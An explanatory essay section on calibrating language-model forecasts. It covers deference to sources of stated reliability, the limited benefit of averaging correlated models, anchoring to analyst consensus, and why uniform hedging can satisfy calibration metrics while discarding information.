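Some models rely less on a source when told it has often been wrong. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) attached a wrong answer to multiple-choice questions and described its source as correct 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. Gemma followed the wrong answer 1.3% of the time when the source was supposedly 20% reliable and 58.6% of the time when it was supposedly 90% reliable. For GPT-5.4 the figures were 7.4% and 9.6%, so the description made little difference. A user who knew that a columnist's predictions came true 60% of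 the time could include that in the prompt, but the benefit would depend on the model. Including it also wouldn't change what the model had learned from the columnist in training.

### Asking several models

Averaging the forecasts of several models works well only if they make different mistakes. Suppose $n$ models have errors of equal size, no overall lean, and a correlation of $r$ between the errors of any two. The mean squared error of their average forecast, as a share of one model's, is

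$$r + \frac{1-r}{n}$$

Averaging three models' forecasts would cut the mean squared error by two-thirds if their errors were uncorrelated. With the correlation of 0.77 that Spiro found among three models, the reduction is only 15%, and averaging a thousand models would not raise it above 23%. Part of that correlation arises because the models are forecasting the same unpredictable outcomes, and averaging can't remove the error this causes.

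Overconfidence absorbed from commentary would be especially hard to remove by averaging several models' forecasts, because it would push them all in the same direction. If three models give 85%, 90% and 95% to an outcome with a 70% chance, their average is 90%, which is still 20 points too high.

Tiwari and colleagues' results fit this. Their best single model had a Brier score of 0.0946, and the best combination of all four models scored 0.0873. The forecasts from markets, crowds and statistical methods scored 0.0757 without the models' forecasts. Adding them reduced the score to 0.0732, so a weaker forecaster can still contribute if its errors are different. On a later set of questions, the gain was similar but could have been due to chance.

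The models contributed least when many people had taken part in the market or crowd. Famous disputes tend to attract many traders, so the market price alone may be the best forecast for them. But if the traders have all read the same columns, the price could contain the same mistake. The models' stated confidence was no better than chance at predicting when they would beat the outside forecast, so it can't be used to pick the right model.

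### Starting from the experts' consensus

Telling a model to start from the experts' consensus and adjust only for good reasons can make its forecasts more like the experts' but less accurate. Wang and colleagues had models forecast companies' earnings per share, either by giving their own figure or by starting from the analysts' average and choosing an adjustment. Starting from the average raised the share of forecasts inside the analysts' range from 41.1% to 59.5%, but it also increased the average error against the earnings that companies later reported.

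A small number of extreme cases probably accounts for most of the increase of 10.8 in earnings per share. The prompt allowed adjustments of at most 3 in either direction. If the models kept to that limit, the anchored forecasts could be so far off only if the analysts' own average missed by at least 7.8, and few companies earn that much per share in a quarter. The effect is milder on other measures. Anchored forecasts beat the median analyst about as often as the other forecasts did, but beat the best analyst 7.4 percentage points less often.

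The two versions also had more in common than the comparison suggests, because both gave the models the analysts' average. And the reports date from 2001 to 2024, so the models may have memorized some of the actual earnings, which would have helped them most when they chose their own figure. The study therefore doesn't prove that consensus is harmful, but it does show that a forecast can move closer to expert opinion without becoming more accurate. This is a serious problem if the experts are overconfident, because a model anchored to them would repeat their error when it answers, even if it had learned nothing from them in training.

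### The cost of hedging everything

The easiest way to stop a model sounding too sure is to make it hedge on every question, and some tests would reward this. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) includes an audit that counts hedging words in answers to contested questions, such as whether seed oils cause inflammation. The audit sets 67% as the minimum hedging rate for a well-calibrated model. A model that put "may" in every answer would pass, even if it could not distinguish doubtful claims from well-supported ones.

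The same thing can happen with probabilities. Suppose a model gives 95% to 50 events, of which 40 happen, and 5% to another 50, of which 10 happen. It is overconfident by 15 points at both ends, and there are two ways to bring its calibration error to zero:

| Forecasts | ECE | Resolution (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% and 5%, as given | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
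| 50% on everything | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| 80% and 20% | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.16 |

Forecasting 50% on everything fixes calibration but discards the model's information, which makes the forecasts worse than the overconfident ones. Moving the overconfident forecasts to 80% and 20% fixes calibration and keeps that information. A fair test of any remedy therefore needs a measure such as resolution or AUC as well as calibration error.

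The remedies differ by that standard. Platt scaling left Claude Sonnet 4's AUC at 0.723 because it never changes the order of the forecasts, while the Beta-Bernoulli calibrator raised it to 0.742. On the unfamiliar question sets, Damani and colleagues' Brier penalty raised AUC from 0.54 to 0.68, so the model's confidence was better at separating right answers from wrong ones, as well as lower overall. With the right-or-wrong reward, AUC was 0.50, no better than chance.

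A forecaster can also be well calibrated but much less accurate than others. After the new calibrator corrected its forecasts, Claude had an ECE of 0.027 on the Metaculus and Polymarket questions, lower than the human forecasters' 0.055. But the humans had a Brier score of 0.061, about half of Claude's 0.125, because they were far better at telling which events would happen.
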